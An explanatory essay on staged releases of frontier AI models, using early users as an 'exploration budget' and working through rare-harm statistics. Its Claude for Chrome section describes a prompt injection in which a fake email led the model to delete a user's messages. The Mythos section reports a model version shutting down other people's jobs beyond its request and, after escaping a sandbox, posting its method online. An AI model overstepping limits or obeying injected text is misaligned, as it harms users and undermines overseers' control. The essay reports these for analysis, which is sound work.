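# Early users as the exploration budget in staged releases of frontier AI models

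## What does it mean to learn a model's risks from its first users?

Staged release means giving people access to an AI model in steps, with time between the steps to find problems. A developer may open a new model to a few companies, watch what happens for some weeks, and then let in paying subscribers or the general public. During this process, the developer learns partly from hired testers and partly from early users, who are the people or organisations with access before it is next widened, whether or not they know they are part of a test. These users and the people around them are likely to be the first to encounter any undiscovered faults in the model.

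### The GPT-2 release

The simplest case is GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of plausible prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, and OpenAI later called its own caution outsized. OpenAI did not adopt a staged release until May.

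OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It used the time between releases for research, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Four outside institutions studied the model, including the full version before its public release. Extremism specialists at the Middlebury Institute further trained copies of GPT-2 on propaganda from four ideologies and found that they learned the nuances fairly quickly. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI's own staff built software to detect GPT-2's text and watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

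In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to publish the largest one, but neither did. The Cornell readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to publish the largest model. It reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not be aware of all threats.

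Most of this evidence came from the partners and from OpenAI's own tests. Public use of the smaller models added a list of benign applications (code completion, grammar correction, poetry). People on the forums also talked about misuse, but OpenAI found no sign that they had acted on it. This is only weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because anyone could download the published versions and run them privately, and state-backed groups are hard to observe in any case, as Solaiman and colleagues noted.

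Staging by size is also weak because early users try a different model from the one whose risks are in question. The smaller model is sometimes a fair guide, as when OpenAI found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions. But the largest version responded more readily to a language other than English in a non-Latin script, and a simple detector that classified the smallest version's text with 88% accuracy was only 74% accurate on the largest version's.

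### Ways to stage access

A developer can also keep the model the same and change who may use it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a release that starts with a small, selected group and expands to more users. The developer controls the number of users and could, in principle, pick them at random.

More often the developer picks its first users by type. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Ordinary subscribers could try Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went at first only to members of a security programme. The launch staged features as well as users, because the two groups differed partly in what the model would do for them. A developer can also add features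 later for everybody. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that OpenAI's original release of GPT-3 only let people send the model queries, and that a developer can add functions such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) to such a service.

The last way is to host the model on the developer's own servers before letting anyone download its weights, the parameters that make up the model. A hosted release is reversible because the developer can withdraw or narrow it to stop further harm, although harm already done may remain. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Every step of the GPT-2 release was therefore irreversible, and staging protected the public only from the model sizes not yet released. A leak can also make a release irreversible. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable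 Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts. Meta limited its language model LLaMA to researchers and others approved case by case, but the weights were public within about a week, according to Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) in *Democratising AI*.

Developers can combine these methods. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists three of them together as an example of a safety measure: giving access only to vetted users, expanding access gradually based on monitoring, and initially withholding downloadable weights.

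### Three purposes

Learning about harms is one purpose of limiting access, but a developer may limit access without trying to learn anything. Seger and colleagues give the usual argument for learning from users: wide use lets developers see how people use and misuse a product in more contexts than they could have tested, or even imagined, internally.

Another purpose is to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of its model Claude Mythos to a group of technology and security firms, because it feared that the model could make large cyberattacks more likely, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The programme, *Project Glasswing*, is meant to let the people who maintain critical software find and repair its flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation,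 and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Early access would make sense even if Anthropic already knew everything about the model's risks, because defenders would still need time to find and repair the flaws.

A developer may also limit access to a model because it lacks computing capacity, which from outside can look the same as caution. Anthropic at first let subscribers use Fable 5 only until 22 June 2026, after which they would have to pay by use, and said it would restore the model to subscriptions when capacity allowed. In a July 2026 post, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the reversal of that plan for the $100 and $200 monthly subscriptions (Willison, 2026). Anthropic now offers Fable 5 and its two successors on all paid plans, though customers on the cheaper plans still pay by use.

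One launch can serve all of these ends. In June 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview, a first stage open only to chosen customers or partners. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) attributes the restriction to a request from the US administration, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms this. OpenAI also gave its own reasons. It wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that the preview would test whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It also wanted the model's security skills to reach defenders. A fast version running on Cerebras chips would go to a limited number of customers while capacity grew.

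The purposes call for different first users. For a head start, the developer should choose whoever can repair the most software. To learn about harms, it needs people who resemble the later public, including careless users, and a few dozen security teams don't represent that public well. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly to bring in a wider range of uses and partly so that outside auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

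### Exploration, and what it costs

Learning a model's risks from its first users is what decision theorists call exploration. To explore is to take an action partly to learn from it, even though it may leave the people it affects now worse off. To exploit is to take the action that looks best given what is already known.

Suppose a clinic sees ten patients, one after another, with the same complaint, and has two remedies. The old remedy cures six patients in ten. The new one cures either everybody or nobody, and the clinic thinks these equally likely. The first patient therefore has a 60% chance of being cured by the old remedy and a 50% chance with the new one. The same is true for each later patient, so a clinic that does its best for each patient in turn never tries the new remedy, and on average it cures six of the ten.

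If the clinic instead tries the new remedy on the first patient, that patient's chance of a cure falls from 60% to 50%, but the clinic learns whether the remedy works before treating the other nine. Half the time it works and the clinic can cure all nine, and otherwise they get the old remedy, with its 60% chance of a cure. Their average chance is therefore 80%, and the expected number of cures among all ten patients is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. Compared with giving everyone the old remedy, the first patient loses 0.1 expected cures and the other nine gain 1.8 between them.

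Real trials are seldom so quick. If the new remedy cures either eight patients in ten or two in ten, one cure raises the probability that it is the good kind from 50% to 80%, and one failure lowers it to 20%. After a failure the clinic would sensibly go back to the old remedy. One time in five that would be a mistake, and a permanent one, since patients on the old remedy reveal nothing about the new. To be surer, the clinic has to try the new remedy on more people. (These are bandit problems, after slot machines with unknown payouts, and there are formal results on how the burden of trying falls on those who arrive early.)

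Releasing a new model is like giving a new remedy, instead of the old one, to the first patients in a queue. People know the faults of the model already in use fairly well, but the new model's risks are uncertain, and early users are the first to face them. The exploration budget is the exposure and expected harm that a developer accepts to learn those risks.

The developer can set the amount of exposure. If 10,000 people use a model 50 times each, there are 500,000 uses, and if one use in 100,000 causes an injury, the expected harm is five injuries. But before release the developer may know only that the rate is somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000, so the expected harm from the same exposure could be anywhere from half an injury to fifty. A developer can therefore fix the budget in users and weeks but can only guess how much harm will result.

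A developer can also expose people to a model's risks and learn little, because what it can observe depends on the form of access. If it hosts the model, it can log activity, trace a complaint and change the safeguards the same day. Once users download the weights, it has to rely on reading forums. For the same exposure, the developer learns more from hosted access and can still end it.

The developer decides how much risk to take, while early users and those around them bear much of the harm. The developer is also the first to learn from that harm. Later users benefit if it fixes the fault, and other companies may benefit if it publishes what it found. The clinic was trying to cure as many of its ten patients as possible, but a developer also has revenue and competitors to consider.

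### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike the clinic's first patient, who had no say, early users mostly choose to join, and some are very keen to. Willison wrote of people losing sleep to get the most out of Fable 5 before their access ran out. Early users also benefit immediately. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix yet exists, and an organisation that fixes one in April is better off than one that has to wait until summer. OpenAI complained that limits like those on its own preview of GPT-5.6 Sol keep the best tools from users and defenders who need them. So for many early users, the new model may be the better choice even on what is known now, and nobody is sacrificing them for later users. This reply has force, but it depends on the users having a fair idea of the risks, and it covers only the people who signed up.

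The options in the clinic also stay the same, whereas developers adjust a model's safeguards while people are using it, and attackers change their methods. A clean record from the first month is therefore evidence about the safeguards and users of that month.

Developers seldom state an exploration budget. When OpenAI explained its May 2019 decision, it listed the factors it had considered, including the ease of generating coherent text, the likelihood that others would replicate the model, and evidence of use in the wild. It did not say how much misuse would have stopped the next step. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication and that the field urgently needed a principled way to do so. Seven years later, the announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol promised wider access in "the coming weeks" and likewise named no level of harm that would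 delay it. The term "exploration budget" therefore implies a figure where developers have usually relied on judgment, although staged releases still involve some exposure and some expected harm.

### Users and bystanders

Harm from a release can fall on the user, as when someone acts on bad medical advice from a chatbot. It can also fall on a bystander, who never chose to take part but is harmed by someone else's use or test of the model. Nearly all the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 would have fallen on bystanders, such as readers of fake articles, people who were impersonated and people who received spam, while those who downloaded the model ran little risk. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Readers outside the study would not have known to be on guard.

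A user's decision to join may justify some risk to that user, but it doesn't justify risk to bystanders, who also get none of the early benefits. Bystanders are also a poor source of information, so the first stage of a release can seem safer than it was. An unhappy user knows which product failed and can complain to the company, but someone who loses money to a well-written phishing message may never learn that a model wrote it. Solaiman observes that once a system is in use, its effects can be hard to trace back to it.

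How much the developer knew beforehand also matters. A harm counts as unknown if the developer has not established before release whether it occurs, how often it occurs or how severe it is. By that standard, most of the harms OpenAI listed in February 2019 were unknown, even though it could name them. For example, it did not know how often people would use GPT-2 for spam. A first stage can help measure such harms because someone can decide in advance what to count. The list also included applications that OpenAI could not yet anticipate, and no one could plan to count those. Users may report unanticipated harms to themselves without being asked. Harms to bystanders are harder to discover because the people affected do not know whom to tell and the developer does not know what to look for.

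## Why do AI companies say they need real users to find risks?

A developer cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of, and AI companies often give this as a reason for learning from real users. OpenAI has made this case most fully. It calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models and using what it learns from their use to make later ones safer. This differs from staged release, which widens access to a single model, but companies often do both and defend them with the same argument.

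### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, describes a change of mind. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Its argument for iterative deployment has four premises:

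1. Progress is continuous, so each system is a modest step beyond the one before.
2. Theory and laboratory experiments cannot predict every way a system will fail.
3. Real use of today's system teaches developers how to make the next one safe.
4. Society needs time to adapt, and it gets that time if new capabilities arrive a little at a time.

OpenAI concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

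The argument depends mostly on the first premise. If the next system could be very different from today's, lessons from today's system may not apply to it, and society may have to adapt all at once anyway. The second premise is the easiest to accept, but it shows only that somebody has to put the model to real use, not how many people should do so or whether they should be employees, paid volunteers or the public.

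OpenAI itself qualified this argument, writing that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also allowed that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might give access only to trusted users, or release the model's outputs but not the model.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI had published some evidence for this view three years earlier, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In June 2020, it began letting outside developers use GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send queries to the model on OpenAI's servers. It started with a private trial and kept a waiting list for more than a year.

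OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. It also found that academic benchmarks were a poor guide to the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions when real users were asking for free text.

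OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared long misleading articles. To test these limits, it let a small number of customers generate longer text, and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger, because they can make misleading content look popular. Exploration with a small group was enough to answer a specific question and change OpenAI's view of a safeguard.

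The rest of the evidence is harder to weigh. OpenAI did not say what share of its users the hundreds of abusers made up, how much harm they did before it stopped them, or how many it missed. It ended the waiting list because it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, but it gave no figures for how well it could do so.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, the first author listed on the 2022 post, later criticised OpenAI's account of its own history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage praised most of the 2025 post but objected to its treatment of GPT-2. OpenAI had attributed its caution in 2019 to the old belief that AGI would arrive all at once, which meant developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. Brundage, who had helped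 to plan the GPT-2 release, said that none of the caution rested on that belief. He considered the release an early example of iterative deployment because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it had learned at each one.

The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage, because none of the misuse that OpenAI feared at the time required a sudden leap in AI. The later account has some support too. When OpenAI published the largest version that November, other groups had already released bigger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The last step was therefore partly practice, though a company can practise for gradual change as well as for a leap.

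Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He argued that if the company remembers its past caution as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company will "just keep shipping". This rule would be especially bad for unknown harms, because nobody has evidence of them before release and early users would always have to supply it.

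### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic opened a pilot of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It admitted 1,000 people from a waiting list. All of them subscribed to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

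The main risk was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* disclosed a test in which a fake security email contained instructions to delete the user's messages, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic ran 123 such test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

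Anthropic opened the pilot knowing that about one in nine of its test attacks still worked. It blocked Claude from financial sites and some other risky categories of site, and made it ask before buying or publishing anything. It looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical, and advised them to start with sites they trusted and avoid medical, legal and financial information. It said it needed the testers because internal tests could not reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make, or the way malicious content appears in practice.

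In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan, citing a more resistant model and better safeguards. An automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against the new model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 10.7% against the original set-up. Anthropic said that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk. In 2026 it made the extension generally available on every paid plan. By then it had a harder test, which used attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to make a model fail. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives a success rate of 16.7% for those attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards from November 2025. Against newer models with newer safeguards, the success rate was between zero and 0.3%.

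The attacks had improved between the two tests while Opus 4.5 had not become worse, so the 1.4% that helped to open the second stage partly reflected how weak the earlier attacks were. This supports Anthropic's claim that a fixed set of tests is not enough, but it is less clear that the improvement came from the 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic said that its growing library of attacks came from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, but did not say how many came from each. It published no count of attacks on the pilot's users, and the results it cited to justify widening access all came from its own tests.

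### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's staff were the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so capable, Anthropic reviewed it for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, which it had not done with any earlier model. Its teams ran about a dozen sets of tests, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests. They found no sign that the model had coherent goals of its own, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

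Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all with early versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's. Another version, told to break out of a sealed computer and contact the researcher, did so and then posted details of its method on public websites. The review had missed the worst of this behaviour because, according to Anthropic, automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions, the worst actions were too rare to show up in a small sample, and a few testers could not supply the variety of everyday work.

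This is the best evidence in any of these releases for OpenAI's second premise. But employees found the problems while using a closely monitored system, so it is also evidence that a developer can learn a lot from real use before any customer is involved.

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, along with credits towards usage, which was priced at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and it urged the partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgment, since its policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to.

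Glasswing mainly gave defenders a head start, and Anthropic tested its safeguards for a general release on a different model. The following week it publicly released Claude Opus 4.7, which was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, with new filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic said that what it learned from the filters in real use would help it release Mythos-class models widely. Testing on Opus 4.7 limited the risk, because attackers who got past the filters would get less help. But Anthropic may also have learned less, since attackers have less reason to break the filters on a weaker model.

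On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, after requiring each to meet its security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. These safeguards would have to be strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things.

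One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic had given up on precision for the time being. Anthropic said much the same when it explained that it had wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even with safeguards that were too broad. Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about security, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned users that this would sometimes happen with harmless requests, and it told them each time a question was passed on. To support the release, Anthropic cited red-teaming, including more than 1,000 hours in which outside testers found no general way around the safeguards, but it cited no results from Opus 4.7's users.

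Besides paying for Fable 5, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data partly to detect new kinds of attack and find out which harmless requests it was blocking.

Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it for everyone, following a US government order. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The filter also blocked ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding.

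The version with fewer safeguards has never reached the general public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, and everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which has more safeguards. Restricted access began as the first stage of a release but has become a lasting division between these two groups of customers.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, which opened on 26 June 2026, was smaller. OpenAI gave a group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the US government, access to the flagship model Sol and two cheaper models. The partners paid for use, at $5 and $30 per million tokens for Sol.

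OpenAI told its trusted partners that its safeguards might refuse or delay legitimate work. One safeguard could pause an answer while a second model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI wanted to know whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. Trusted partners are well suited to answering the second question, because they have real work to do and will complain if something blocks it. They can say much less about misuse, since OpenAI chose them for being unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI partly made up for this by having outside experts continue their attacks on the model during the preview. OpenAI did not name any result that the preview had to produce before the next stage.

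### Does the argument hold up?

In a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi called gradual iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure". He argued that releasing a product with known problems does nothing to solve them, and that nobody would accept such a plan from a drug company. He is right that release alone fixes nothing. But the developers also claim that they watch what happens and repair what they find, and they did change something as a result in the cases of GPT-3's length limits and Fable 5's filter. His objection is stronger against releases where the developer does not say what it is looking for or what would make it stop.

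OpenAI's 2025 post sets no such limit. It refers readers to the company's Preparedness Framework, which contains thresholds, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the critical one for cybersecurity. But that threshold concerns what a model can do in tests before release. It doesn't set the number of injured users or bystanders that would end a release already under way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for present models but thinks it works only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". He cites GPT-2 as a model tested while it could still be turned off, but its release was irreversible, so his point applies better to hosted models such as Fable 5, which Anthropic did turn off.

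Critics also point out that the argument suits the companies. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's post was an excuse to release products before making sure they were safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most expensive generally available model, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's head of product management attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

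The argument can be true even if the company making it has a commercial motive, and Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from most customers for two months. But the motive makes the missing limits more serious. A company that earns more each time it widens access has a reason to read ambiguous results as good news, which is harder to do if it has said beforehand what a bad result would be.

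Staging may also add little when a new model is only slightly more capable than one already in wide use, because there is not much left to discover and a developer with good tests and monitoring might find it without a separate first stage. This is a fair objection to staging every minor update. But risk can rise even when the model changes little, as it did when Anthropic put Claude into a browser, where any web page could carry an attack.

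Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. After a large change, experience with the old model is a poor guide to the new one. Releasing a single model in stages therefore matters most when the change is large, which is also when early users face the most uncertainty.

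Some defenders of public release reply that delay makes the eventual change larger. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that if a company holds back a release but keeps developing and using its models internally, the gap between its models and those the public has seen will grow, leaving the public less prepared for the next release. The essay also argues that previews for selected partners miss most of the benefit, because society at large learns little from them. Its author would have released Mythos soon after training.

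This is a good argument for the fourth premise, about society adapting, but it depends on development continuing at full speed. The essay therefore advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release may help other companies speed up their research. The short term matters a great deal to early users and bystanders, because a more gradual path for society does little for someone harmed in the first month.

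## How many people must use a model before a rare harm shows?

Real use reveals a harm only if it happens to somebody and the developer finds out. A small first stage may reveal a common fault, but finding a rare one takes far more users than the 1,000 subscribers who first tried Claude for Chrome or the roughly 50 organisations that first received Claude Mythos Preview.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model injures each user with probability p, independently of the others. One user escapes injury with probability 1 − p, and n users all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one injury is therefore:

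1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a stage of 1,000 users has a 63% chance of including at least one case. Stages of that size would average one case, but some would have two or three and others none.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once, the developer needs enough users, n, that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the chance that the harm affects any one user. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The developer therefore needs about 3,000 users for a harm that affects one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for a harm that affects one in 100,000.

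The same calculation works in reverse. If n people have used the model without a case, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no cases among n people would be less than 5%. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and gave it for groups of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is within 1% of 3/n for 1,000 people.

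A 1,000-user pilot without an injury is therefore consistent with any injury rate below about 1 in 333. If the developer then admitted a million people, as many as 3,000 could be injured. Drug regulators accept a similar limit. In *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for drugs that people take for long periods, the European Medicines Agency anticipates that about 1,500 people will take a new drug during its development. It does not expect their experience to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

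A clean record should also change a developer's beliefs very little when the harm is rare. Suppose the developer thinks a model either injures one user in 100,000 or injures nobody, and considers the two equally likely. Even if the model does injure one user in 100,000, a stage of 1,000 users would pass without injury 99% of the time. A clean result should therefore lower the developer's estimated probability of the harm only from 50% to 49.75%.

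*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur 2026) makes a similar calculation for safety tests. A few hundred trials can give good evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model fails on 1% of prompts rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.1% failure rate rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

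So far this section has considered a single harm that the developer can specify. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next use is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. Naturalists have the same problem with undiscovered species, and the classic estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 2%.

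Li and colleagues devised an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried it on records of coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. That is weak assurance for a product with millions of users, and the figure depends on how finely one divides failures into kinds.

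### When most injuries go unreported

The formulas so far assume that the developer hears about every injury. In practice it hears about only some of them, through complaints, the news or its own monitoring. If it hears about a share r, pr replaces p in the formulas. If a harm injures one user in 100,000 and the developer hears about 10% of cases, it should expect its first report after about a million users and ten injuries. For a 95% chance of a report, it needs three million users, about thirty of whom would be injured.

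If a fraction r of injuries is reported, an average of 1/r injuries occur up to and including the first report, however rare the harm is. A rarer harm means only that more people use the model before the developer finds out. A developer that waits for three similar reports before acting should expect thirty injuries if one in ten is reported.

For this harm, stages of different sizes compare as follows.

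| Users | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury | Chance of at least one report | Rates ruled out if there are no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | above 1 in 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | above 1 in 333 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% | above 1 in 3,333 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 63% | above 1 in 33,333 |

A stage of 1,000 users will almost certainly injure nobody in this way, so it will not reveal the harm either. The developer will probably discover such a harm only in a much larger stage or after general release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to solve this problem by prediction. If the developer goes straight from 1,000 users to ten million, it should expect about 100 injuries unless it reacts before all of them have used the model.

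Small stages are better at revealing common faults. If a fault injures one user in 100 and the developer learns of 10% of cases, about ten of the first 1,000 users will be injured, and the developer has a 63% chance of receiving at least one report.

The 10% reporting rate is an assumption, but medicine offers some support for it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had looked intensively for side effects and checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median share that went unreported was 94% across all the studies and 85% among those of specific serious reactions. At those rates, the first report would come after about 17 injuries and 7 injuries, respectively.

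For AI, the nearest evidence concerns bad answers. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same requests, they failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible.

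People may be readier to complain about an injury than about a bad answer, but a user who objects during a conversation has not necessarily told the company. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that people commonly just rephrased a request that had gone wrong. Inexperienced users often gave up, and some did not know they could send feedback.

A developer can raise the reporting rate. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel, 2026) describes a Saudi hospital that put QR codes for a report form on its medicine labels and trained its staff. The hospital received 11 reports in the four months before the change and 156 in the four months after, a third of them from patients and the public. There was no comparison hospital, and nobody knows how many reactions went unreported in either period. Still, if a developer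 raised its reporting rate from 10% to 50%, the expected number of injuries before the first report would fall from ten to two, without exposing anyone else to the model.

Reporting rates also differ between groups of people and are hard to estimate, as Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They show that a developer can still identify groups at higher risk without knowing the rates exactly, by comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average. Its risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This method doesn't show how many people are harmed in total.

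### Harms that also happen without AI

People lost money to fraud and acted on bad medical advice before chatbots existed, so a report that this happened to a user does not show that the model caused it. Even a close study of the case may not establish the cause. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients were taking the drug blamed it for five deaths. Three of those patients had been taking a placebo, according to *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*.

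The developer therefore has to compare users with similar people who do not have the model, and this takes much larger numbers. Suppose one person in 10,000 suffers some injury anyway, and the model doubles the rate to two in 10,000. For small rates, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). The required size is about 235,000 people per group. We would then expect about 24 injuries in the group without the model and 47 in the group with it, a gap just large enough to distinguish from chance.

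If the injury never happened without AI, 30,000 users would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Given the background rate, the developer needs 470,000 people in all. If it hears about only 10% of injuries in each group, it needs 4.7 million.

The rule of three is also less reassuring when the background rate is low. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months without a case of liver failure. That rules out rates above 1 in 1,000 a year. But if the background rate is 1 in 100,000 a year, the drug could still multiply the risk almost a hundredfold.

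Rotavirus vaccines show how hard it is to find a rare harm. The first one, which the United States began using in 1998, caused intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part, in about one extra infant per 10,000. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) recounts that trials before licensing had found no association. The trials had included a few cases, too few to be statistically significant, but officials listed the condition as a possible side effect and set up a search for it in the national database of reports. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, 15 reports led officials to suspend use of the vaccine within a year.

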